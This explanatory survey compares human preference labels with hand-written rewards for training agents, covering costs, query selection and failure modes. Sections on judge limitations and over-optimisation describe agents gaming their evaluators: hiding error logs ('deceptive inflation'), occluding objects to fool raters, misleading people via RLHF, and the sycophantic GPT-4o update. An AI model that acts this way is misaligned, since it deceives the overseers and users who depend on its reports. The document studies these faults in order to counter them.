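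Money is often better spent on labelling new pairs than on collecting extra votes for the same pairs. If each vote is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, three votes on one pair provide 0.59 bits of information about the right answer, while one vote on each of three pairs provides 0.83 bits in total. Repeated votes are still useful on a small sample to measure how much the judges disagree.

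### What labelling campaigns have cost

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human judges took three to five seconds per question. Collecting 700 labels for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game took between 30 minutes and five hours. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 labels and less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that about 5,000 labels cost $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. That is about 0.7 cents per label. The $36 covers only the time spent answering, not recruiting the judges, writing instructions or checking the answers.

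Metcalf and colleagues used far more labour because they wanted to study the labels themselves. They recruited 2,033 people for three tasks and collected about 280,000 judgements, an average of 138 per person. At four seconds per judgement, that would take about 310 hours. Each agent trained on only 1,000 labelled pairs, so one judgement per pair would have required about 3,000 judgements for all three tasks, plus replacements for discarded pairs.

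### What a reward function costs

A reward function has no price per label, but someone has to write, test and repair it. For their driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward with eight factors, including driving events and several penalties. Finding suitable weights can take dozens of adjustments, as it did for the simulated moon lander. Even then, the reward may need repair, as many did for the hunger-and-thirst grid world.

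The reward also depends on measurements, which may require extra equipment. Minecraft already counts the logs in a player's inventory, so a reward for wood needs nothing more. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a table-cleaning robot, where designers would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensors. Someone would first have to build and test a way to detect dirt. A simulator can report the force of a robot's grip directly, but a physical robot needs a force sensor.

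Once the reward and its instruments work, scoring another attempt costs almost nothing. The designer can reuse the same reward in many training runs, but still has to audit the results.

### A break-even calculation

The cost of labelling has a fixed part F_L, for the interface, instructions and checks, and a part that grows with the number of labels n. If the reward function costs F_R and each label costs c, the two approaches cost the same when

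$$F_L+nc=F_R,\qquad n^*=\frac{F_R-F_L}{c}$$

Labels are cheaper below n* and the reward function is cheaper above it. The cost of a label is

$$c=k\,t\,w$$

where k is the number of votes per pair, t the hours per vote and w the hourly pay.

The following figures are round assumptions, not measured rates. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs 20 hours to set up the labelling, so F_L is $2,000. Writing and testing the reward takes 30 hours, with an even chance of 20 more hours of repair, so the expected time is 40 hours and F_R is $4,000. Crowd workers earn $20 an hour and take four seconds to compare two clips. Experts earn $100 an hour and take an hour to read each transcript, the written record of what an agent did, so they need two hours to compare two transcripts.

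| | Two-second clips | Hour-long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one label | $0.022 | $200 |
| Total for 700 labels, with set-up | $2,016 | $142,000 |
| Total for 5,500 labels, with set-up | $2,122 | $1,102,000 |
| Break-even number of labels | 90,000 | 10 |

For short clips, fixed costs determine whether human labels or an environment reward is cheaper. If the reward took only 15 hours of work, it would cost less than human labels even before anyone had labelled a clip. Extra votes can change this by raising the cost per label. With 50 votes per pair, a label costs $1.11 and the break-even point falls to 1,800 labels.

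Reading accounts for most of the cost of labelling transcripts. A reward for hour-long tasks may take much more than 40 hours of work, but even at $40,000 the break-even point is only 190 labels. If a good summary lets experts judge each transcript in 15 minutes, a label costs $50, and the break-even point with the original $4,000 reward is 40 labels.

Ranking several transcripts together also saves reading time. An expert who reads ten transcripts in ten hours and ranks them produces 45 comparisons for $1,000, or about $22 each. These comparisons overlap, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A ranking of ten items contains at most 21.8 bits, no more information than about 22 independent comparisons. Dividing the $1,000 by 22 gives about $46 per comparison, still less than the $200 it costs to have the expert read a separate pair for each one.

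The case for using a reward function is stronger when training is repeated. Ten runs that each need 700 new labels would add about $156 for clips, but $1.4 million for transcripts. This calculation applies only if someone can write an adequate reward function. Otherwise, the designer can only look for ways to buy fewer or cheaper judgements.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Active query selection means choosing the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent judges the ones on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

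Reward models can disagree about behaviour that a good policy would never produce. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares value functions, which estimate the total reward still to come. For human comparison, it selects the two trajectories whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. Suppose one value function gives two trajectories 8 and 3, while another gives them 4 and 6. The first function puts the first trajectory ahead by 5 and the second puts it behind by 2, so they disagree by 7.

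Yang and colleagues trained agents on existing recordings of robot-arm tasks, with ten questions allowed per task, and changed only how the method chose those questions. Over seven tasks, normalised returns averaged 83 with their rule, 58 with random pairs and 57 with pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models. Part of such scores came from the recordings themselves, since on another set of seven tasks, agents trained with a reward of zero everywhere still averaged 37, against 60 for the full method.

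Another rule is to choose the pair with the largest expected information gain. If M reward models predict probabilities p₁ to p_M that the judge will prefer the first clip, the gain is

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

where H(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. If two models predict 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 0.53 bits, because either answer would count strongly against one of them. If both predict 0.5, the gain is zero. The answer is then uncertain, but it can't show which model is better. The rule also favours questions with clear answers. Predictions of 0.6 and 1.0 give a gain of 0.24 bits, while 0.5 and 0.9 give only 0.15, although both differ by 0.4.

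Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested rules for selecting which questions to ask, using 12 tasks with 60 questions each and five methods of representing uncertainty in the reward model. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random selection with all five methods. These tests used synthetic labels. When the researchers trained on labels from a crowd, none of the methods predicted the answers well, which the researchers attribute to differences between people's preferences.

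Better selection matters most when labels are expensive. At $200 per label, asking 60 questions instead of 700 would save $128,000. At two cents per label, it would save about $13, less than the cost of an engineer's time to set up the selection method. Neither experiment shows that 60 answers would be enough for transcripts.

### How few questions are enough in theory

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number of questions put to people need not grow with the length of training, as Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* Their method turns preferences into approximate rewards that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use.

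The method keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far, and one fixed reference trajectory. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the method calculates how far above or below the reference each candidate places it. If the candidates nearly agree, the method returns one of their values without asking anyone. If they disagree, it asks for many comparisons between the new trajectory and the reference. It converts the share of votes into a difference in reward, then discards candidates that no longer fit.

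With this method, the agent needs no more practice than the same algorithm needs with environment reward. The number of questions depends on how complex the possible reward functions are.

The proof requires that the true reward be among the candidates and that the designer know the formula that links differences in reward to votes. Judges must also be less than perfectly consistent, so that the designer can infer the size of a difference from the share of votes. Suppose policy A always produces a middling attempt, while policy B produces an excellent one half the time and a bad one otherwise. If an excellent attempt is worth 10 and a bad one 0, B averages 5, so B is better if a middling attempt is worth 4, and A is better if it is worth 6. Judges who always pick the better attempt would give identical answers in both cases.

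Large differences are hard to estimate even with imperfect judges. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, estimating a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 votes. A difference of 5 takes about 3,800, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. The result therefore shows that training on preferences can be efficient as training gets longer, but individual questions can still require many votes.

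### When to ask again

Collecting all the labels before training saves scheduling work, but the agent soon behaves in ways the judges never saw. When Christiano and colleagues tried this with synthetic labels in Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

In their main experiments, they asked judges questions throughout training, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. They therefore asked the same number of questions each time training doubled in length. For example, if judges answer 100 questions between steps 10,000 and 20,000, they answer another 100 between 20,000 and 40,000. The reward model gets many labels early, when it has had the least training, and still gets some on later behaviour.

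Metcalf and colleagues instead asked for labels in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart. The last round came at step 190,000 of 500,000, so the agent trained for more than half of the run without new labels. Rounds are easier to organise than a steady flow of questions, but the designer should still keep some of the labelling budget for the end of training, when the agent may have found behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly.

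### AI models as cheap labellers

A language or vision-language model can answer the same questions without a human judge. In an early example, *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used fixed rules to summarise trajectories from two small grid-world games in text, recording whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and what important events occurred. A language model then chose the better trajectory. On a door-unlocking task, an agent trained on these choices learned in less than half as many steps as one trained on the game's own reward.

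This saved the researchers from choosing reward weights, but they still had to decide which events to record. The reward model for the door task received only three numbers: success, the number of steps and how often the agent dropped the key. A designer who already has those numbers might be able to write a reward directly.

More recent models can judge images. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna to label scenes from three robot-arm tasks. A run needed between 182 and 1,456 calls to the model, depending on the question format. The table shows the trained robots' success rates, with the range across the eight main labelling methods, which each used at least 728 calls.

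| Task | Success with AI labels | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 74–92% | 86% |
| Closing a door | 39–54% | 100% |
| Pressing a button | 7–45% | 88% |

The cheapest version made 182 calls, each ranking three images. On the drawer task it averaged 49 per cent, with individual runs ranging from 0 to 85 per cent. The researchers also had to choose camera angles carefully and make the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test on another task.

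These success rates also reflect how well the reward model and the policy learned, so they can't be read as error rates for the labels. A designer has to measure label errors separately to work out how many labels are needed. If errors are random, a labeller who is wrong 10 per cent of the time provides 0.53 bits per answer, and one who is wrong 30 per cent of the time provides 0.12. The less accurate labeller has to answer about four and a half times as many questions to provide the same information. More answers don't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for tidy-looking failures.

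Even if an AI labeller is free, measuring its error rate takes human labels. If it agrees with people on 80 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error of that agreement rate is 4 percentage points. Those 100 human answers cost about $2 for two-second clips and $20,000 for hour-long transcripts.

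## Where human judgements mislead the agent

Human labels can also reward something other than what the designer wants. Judges may not see what matters in a clip, the training formula may model their answers incorrectly, and people may want different things. A reward model trained on the labels adds errors of its own, which the agent can learn to exploit.

### What the judges cannot see

People judging video clips can't see torque, so an agent trained only on their judgements isn't penalised for straining its motors. An agent can also get better ratings by exploiting what judges miss. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Because people judged it from two-dimensional images, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching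 for it, which looked the same on screen.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. They assume that a judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. If what happened fully determines what the judge sees, a reward model with unlimited labels learns the judge's estimate instead of the true return:

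$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid o(\tau))\,G(\tau')$$

Here o(τ) is what the judge sees of trajectory τ, B is the probability the judge assigns to each trajectory τ′ that could have produced that observation, and G is the true return.

The main example is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. An empty log could mean that the agent hid an error or that it never tried. A trusting judge who sees an empty log puts the chance of a hidden error at 0.1, and so values the log at −0.6.

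| Behaviour | True average return | Judge's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this judge's labels teaches the agent to hide errors. The training would stop teaching this only if the judge believed that more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for when an agent scores well by making the judge overestimate its performance.

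A suspicious judge causes a different fault, overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to show that it did the work. For instance, if a package installs silently and the judge takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read.

Lang and colleagues proved that if no policy both looks best to human evaluators and is best, the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults. More labels from evaluators with the same view do not help, since the proof already assumes unlimited labels. The result also covers direct preference losses, which use no reward model.

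One possible remedy is to adjust the training formula to account for the judge's beliefs. In four tests with a simulated judge, ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though one of those successes was luck, according to the theory behind the correction. In the fourth test, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the judge's answers could not reveal how it valued the two ways of installing. The correction also requires the designer to know what the judge believes about everything it can't see, which is hard to find out from real people.

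Showing the judge more is simpler. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a 2026 study, has evidence from automated evaluators, which score robot videos in place of people. Hiding the decisive camera view lowered the accuracy of nearly every evaluator. Evaluators with a separate input for each camera recovered what a reduced view hid, but their verdicts changed depending on which camera was the main one. When no camera showed the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress, and none could report that the evidence was insufficient, which the "cannot tell" option lets human judges do.

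A designer can test whether the usual clips hide something important by having people judge a sample of pairs twice, first from those clips and later with a second camera, force readings or the complete log. Some answers will change anyway, so people should also judge another sample twice from the same clips. If they change 5 of 50 answers when the clips stay the same but 20 of 50 when they see the full log, the usual clips leave out something that matters to them.

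### What a label means

A judge who sees everything can still mean something different from what the training formula assumes. As Christiano and colleagues use it, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with more summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible play. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it equals

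$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V*(s) is the highest return the agent could still earn from situation s. A segment has zero regret if every action in it was the best available.

Their experiments used a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. In a simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, a coin has a reward of 1 and reaching the destination has a reward of 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination, so the most it can earn is 44. In one segment it drives two moves towards the destination, and in the other it drives two moves away and picks up a coin.

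| | Towards the destination | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the segment | −2 | −1 |
| Best return still available afterwards | 46 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Chance that a judge prefers it, by summed reward | 27% | 73% |
| Chance that a judge prefers it, by regret | 95% | 5% |

Suppose people prefer the clip in which the van drives towards the destination. A system that assumes people choose the clip with the higher total reward has to explain that preference using only the rewards inside the two clips, so it may conclude that people dislike coins.

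Knox and colleagues tested the two models on online workers, who were taught the game's rewards as sums of money and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Excluding people who misunderstood the task or were too inattentive left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted individual answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the person's actual answer.

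The regret model also learned near-optimal play from small sets of labels more often than the summed-reward model did. With large sets, both models learned it every time. Knox and colleagues collected some of the pairs only to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than an agent acting at random.

Regret is harder to use because it depends on the best possible play. In a small grid, the researchers could estimate the best play from policies they had prepared in advance. In Minecraft, neither the designer nor the judge may know what the best play is.

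Summed reward has another weakness in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. Adding 2 to the reward for every move turns a penalty of 1 into a gain of 1. The predicted preferences stay the same, because the two segments in a pair have the same number of moves. But an agent that gains 1 per move may collect the most reward by never finishing the task. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can give away information about the goal. The resulting fixed length also prevents an agent from gaining reward by prolonging the task.

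When people's answers don't fit the formula, a designer can change either the formula or how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again mostly in the delivery game. The table shows whether the answers moved significantly closer to the target model.

| Change to the labelling | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
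|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's summed reward or regret on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then collect labels in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes | No |

The numbers on screen come from the true reward, which a designer who needs human labels does not have. People can be taught without it, but the teaching can tire them. Those who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned summed reward.

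Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Asking about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making" led to better learned rewards than the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", even though only the question about outcomes shifted the answers significantly. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither of two reworded questions brought answers significantly closer to its intended model. The groups were small, so a designer should test the wording on their own judges.

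Preference labels that fit the preference model better do not guarantee a better agent. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge behaviour by its summed reward, their labels matched the model closely, but the reward function learned from them performed worse than one learned from untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to ambiguities in summed reward itself.

A pilot can include a few pairs like the two van segments, in a simple situation where the designer knows the rewards. If judges mostly choose the van that heads for its destination, the designer should not treat their labels as comparisons of the total reward within each segment.

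### When people want different things

Suppose annotators prefer a robot that walks fast to one that walks steadily in 60 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of 0.41 between the two scores. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers speed or 60 per cent of people always prefer speed and 40 per cent always prefer steadiness. An agent trained on the pooled labels learns to walk fast. In the second case, 40 per cent of users get a robot they dislike every time.

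When people disagree in their judgements, asking them about the same pairs on another day helps to show why. People who repeat their own answers but differ from one another probably want different things. Those who often contradict their own earlier answers may be careless or have no strong preference.

People can rate similar behaviour inconsistently. In *Pref-GUIDE*, 50 people gave numerical feedback while they watched agents perform three tasks. Their ratings often differed widely between nearly identical stretches of behaviour at least 100 steps apart. Live ratings may be harder to keep steady than comparisons, so this result does not show how often people would contradict themselves when comparing clips.

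Quality checks can conceal real differences of opinion among labellers. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported selecting labellers who agreed with its researchers. Such a filter removes careless workers, but also careful ones whose preferences differ from the researchers'. Majority voting is similarly limited because it cancels out independent mistakes but not those that most labellers share.

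One remedy is to sort users into groups and train a separate reward model and policy for each, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. Their users label single trajectory segments as good or bad. The method first trains a network on everyone's trajectories without labels, so that it learns how the robot moves before the noisy labels are used. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best fits their labels and retraining each reward model mainly on the labels of its own users.

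For example, suppose a user has labelled four segments. One reward model gives the user's answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.40. Another gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.05. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first model's group is about 0.89. Users outside a group still slightly influence its reward model, which keeps a small group's model from fitting its members' labels too closely.

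On four simulated walking and running robots, training one policy per group of users did better than training a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, on all three of the researchers' measures of overall benefit. Individual users supplied too few labels to train reliable policies of their own. The designer has to choose the number of groups, and each extra policy needs its own safety checks.

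### When the agent exploits the reward model

A reward model makes errors even if every label is correct, and training favours behaviour that the model scores too highly. Suppose 100 behaviours are all worth 5, and the reward model scores each with a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 7.5 on average, although that behaviour is no better than the rest. Training searches through far more than 100 behaviours and keeps moving towards those with the highest scores. When training raises the predicted score while true performance stops improving or falls, the agent has over-optimised the reward model.

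Over-optimisation explains the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all the labels at the start. The labels were synthetic, so human error was not the cause. The reward model was trained only on a beginner's play, and it learned the part of the true reward that penalises losing a point. A long rally loses no points, so the agent had no incentive to end one.

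Collecting new labels during training addresses this error only if the judges can see what is wrong, so more labels from people watching the same camera view would not have corrected the robot hand.

The three reward models that Christiano and colleagues used to choose pairs also formed an ensemble, meaning that the system averaged their scores. If the models made independent errors of size 1, averaging would reduce the error to about 0.58. In practice the models learn from the same judges and share many mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the score is right. The researchers also tested a single model, but they switched to choosing pairs at random at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

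A penalty for moving away from the original policy, which can limit the damage from a flawed environment reward, can do the same for a flawed reward model. Casper and colleagues include such a term in their general formula for training on human feedback:

$$\text{score}=\hat r(x)+\lambda(\theta,\theta_{\text{new}},x)$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for an output x, and λ lowers the total as the new policy θ_new departs from the original θ. One common choice for λ is −β log(p_new/p_old), where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original policies give to the action, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training raises an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.39, so the action has to gain more than that in predicted reward to raise the total. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the original policy rarely tried,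 so a larger β suits an agent that already works well and needs only small corrections.

None of these remedies shows whether exploitation has happened. To find out, the designer needs a judge whose verdicts are never used in training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) follows this rule for image generators. The training reward came from software that reads the text in an image, while the tests used separate evaluators and a small set of human comparisons. For an agent, the independent judge could be people who see the full log or a camera view that the usual labellers never get. If the training score keeps rising while their verdicts stay flat, the designer should stop training and collect new labels.

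### Do people fall for it too?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that an agent that fools a reward model can also fool the people who might otherwise catch it. They trained a language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for its choice, using scores from a reward model trained on a public collection of preference labels. People then had three minutes to check each answer against the story.

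After the agent was trained, the share of its answers that people accepted rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. People accepted 70 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 47 per cent before.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) describes serious faults in the experiment. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model saw only the opening of the story, which wasn't enough to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the predicted reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in over-optimisation. They then gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. Accuracy stayed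 close to chance when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the test with people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original result shows that hurried judges can accept more wrong answers after such training, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens when the models have the information they need. A designer can reduce the risk by checking, before training, that an expert could judge answers correctly using only the information the reward model receives.

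### User ratings and the sycophantic ChatGPT update

A product's users can supply many labels at almost no cost, but their ratings reflect what they like at the time. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

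OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no test that separated the effects. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

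Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training, so it was a poor way to discover that those ratings were at fault. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the ratings look good.

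## Experiments that trained the same agent from both signals

Several research groups have trained the same kind of agent on human labels, on synthetic labels and on the environment reward. Christiano and colleagues did this with simulated robots and Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents that had first imitated recordings of a human player, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Metcalf and colleagues compared the three signals on a simulated walker, and Yuan and colleagues did so on robots, games and driving.

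| Experiment | Tasks | How the agent learned | Runs behind each human-label result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 8 simulated robot tasks, 7 Atari games | Practice, with new labels throughout | 1 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 Atari games | Imitation, then practice with new labels | 1 |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Standing, walking, running | Practice, with labels in ten rounds | 10, from one pool of labels |
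| Yuan and colleagues | 24 robot datasets, 5 Atari games, 3 driving scenarios | Recordings only | 3 |

With all three signals, the gap between environment reward and human labels splits into the cost of using comparisons and a reward model, and the cost of replacing the program with people:

$$J_{\text{reward}}-J_{\text{human}}=(J_{\text{reward}}-J_{\text{synthetic}})+(J_{\text{synthetic}}-J_{\text{human}})$$

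In one set of robot tests by Yuan and colleagues, agents trained on environment reward had an average score of 81.6. The average was 73.7 for agents trained on comparisons generated from that reward, and 73.3 for agents trained on comparisons made by people. Switching from reward to comparisons therefore lowered the score by 7.9 points, and having people make the comparisons lowered it by only another 0.4.

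### A score that favours one side

Most of these experiments score agents by the environment reward, which one of the agents also trained on. If training worked perfectly, that agent would reach the highest possible return. An agent trained on human labels can therefore score higher only if the reward-trained agent missed the best policy and the labels guided learning better.

A win for human labels therefore shows that they made the task easier to learn, not that the agent's behaviour suits people better. A loss is harder to interpret, because the judges may value something the test doesn't measure. Suppose one Minecraft agent cuts four logs in a forest and another gets five by taking apart a villager's house. Judges who care about the village prefer the first agent, but it scores lower on a test that counts logs.

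Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score. With either synthetic or human labels, the reward model may fit the labels badly, or the agent may fail to maximise the predicted reward. With human labels, people may also make mistakes or want something that the game's score doesn't measure. The score alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

The researchers knew about this limit. Christiano and colleagues aimed only to do nearly as well as training on the reward. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated agents using predefined rewards, which a real application may not have.

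### What comparisons cost before people are involved

Christiano and colleagues found that, on simulated robots, agents trained with 700 synthetic preference labels nearly matched agents trained on the environment reward, and agents trained with 1,400 labels did slightly better. They suggest that the reward model made learning easier because it rewarded any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

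Atari games were harder. On Beam Rider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agents trained on labels eventually did nearly as well but learned more slowly, and on Breakout and Space Invaders they never matched the agents trained on the reward.

Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained with the same algorithm on the true game score. Agents trained on synthetic labels scored lower on seven of nine games and higher on Pong and Private Eye. They reached 79 per cent of the reward-trained agents' score on Beam Rider, 27 per cent on Breakout and 4 per cent on Seaquest. The labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's steps, whereas the game score covered all of them.

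None of the agents trained on labels learned to surface in Seaquest, a game in which the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. Bringing up a full load of divers earns far more than shooting an enemy, but a label records only which clip was better, not by how much. The experiment had also removed the breaks between games, so an agent lost little when it ran out of air, and never surfacing gave it extra time for shooting.

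The learning algorithm can matter as much as the signal. Ibarz and colleagues compared their results without demonstrations to those of Christiano and colleagues, who had used a different algorithm. With several thousand synthetic labels each, one algorithm scored 1,600 on the driving game Enduro and 3,000 on Beam Rider, while the other scored 0 and 10,000.

Yuan and colleagues found similar differences when agents learned only from recordings. They tested three algorithms made for this purpose (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model, a simple network that scores each step separately and a transformer that takes earlier steps into account. The table gives averages over nine datasets from three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

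| Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Synthetic labels, simple network | Crowd labels, simple network | Synthetic labels, transformer | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With CQL, moving from the reward to synthetic labels lowered the score by 27 points. But on nine datasets from a simulated robot hand, the same algorithm averaged 2.1 with the reward, 42.4 with synthetic labels and 40.2 with crowd labels. Since synthetic labels helped about as much as crowd labels, the gain came from the learned reward and how it suited the algorithm. Testing only the reward and the crowd labels would have made human judgement look like the cause.

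A few labels can appear to be enough when an agent learns from recordings. In a 2026 experiment, Zhou and Biyik used 68 synthetic labels for each of 12 tasks, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of them wrong. Averaged over the tasks, their agents performed as well as reward-trained agents or slightly worse. The recordings probably accounted for part of that performance, as they did in Yang and colleagues' robot-arm tests. Zhou and Biyik used their crowd labels only to test reward models, so none of the agents they compared were trained on human labels.

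An environment reward can also be reused more reliably than a learned reward model. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models from successful runs with synthetic labels, without collecting more labels. The new agents never did significantly better than the originals. On three games they did much worse, because they learned to raise the predicted reward with behaviour that lowered the game score. A designer who plans to reuse a reward model should therefore plan to collect new labels in each run.

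### Replacing the program with people

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. At half the efficiency, 700 human labels are as useful as 350 synthetic ones. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often gave results similar to about 3,300 synthetic ones.

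Each of these human results comes from a single training run, while the synthetic and reward results are averages of three or five runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. The labelling also varied between tasks. A researcher judged two of the robot tasks because time was short, and on a third task a contractor departed from the labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

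The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, a game in which a character changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them. Ibarz and colleagues later found that people's labels for this game missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but that the predicted reward still followed the game score well over 1,000 steps. Their agents, which also had demonstrations to imitate, played about equally well with human and synthetic labels.

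Yuan and colleagues reported that agents trained on crowd labels did better than agents trained on synthetic labels in all five Atari games tested, and performed comparably to agents trained on the game's own reward. The table shows their averages, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Game | Game reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
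| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

On Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences between crowd and synthetic labels were smaller than the variation between runs. Crowd labels clearly did better than synthetic labels on Breakout, and probably did on Qbert. But on Breakout the crowd-trained agent scored less than half as much as the reward-trained agent, so the claim of parity with the game's reward doesn't hold for every game.

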